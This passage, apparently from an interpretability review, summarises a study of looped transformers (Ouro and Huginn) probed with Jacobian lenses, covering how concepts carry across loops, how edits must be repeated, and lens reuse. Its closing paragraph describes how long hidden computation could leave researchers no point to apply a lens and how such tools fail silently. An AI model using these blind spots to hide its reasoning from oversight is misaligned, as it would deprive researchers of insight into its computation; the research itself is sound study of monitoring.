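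A model could also do much more hidden computation before it produces each output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two models that do this by running the same layers repeatedly. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn repeats a core of four layers, which ran sixteen times in these experiments.

A Jacobian lens aimed at Ouro's final output returned mostly punctuation during the first three loops. When Wang and Reid aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop, they found meaningful content from the second loop on. One prompt asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The lens could carry the concept "Italy" from the middle of a loop to its end, but not into the next loop, even though other checks found the concept there. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the end of every loop to give a usable prediction.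 Each loop converts its results into that form, and the next loop encodes them again. Huginn has no such requirement and keeps its content from one repetition to the next, but the lens works over only about two repetitions.

Edits have to follow the same structure. In Ouro, researchers must repeat an edit in every remaining loop, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. But in Huginn, editing only the last stretch worked as well as editing every stretch. Lenses fitted to different repetitions of Huginn's core were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, because every repetition uses the same weights. A lens trained on one repetition can therefore be reused on another.

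If a model computed for much longer between outputs, and its training did not encourage decodable intermediate results, researchers might have no suitable point at which to apply a lens. They might not notice, because these tools can fail without an error message. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector that has stopped working has no effect. In a looped model, standard recording software overwrites a layer's activations each time the layer runs, so it keeps only those from the last loop.
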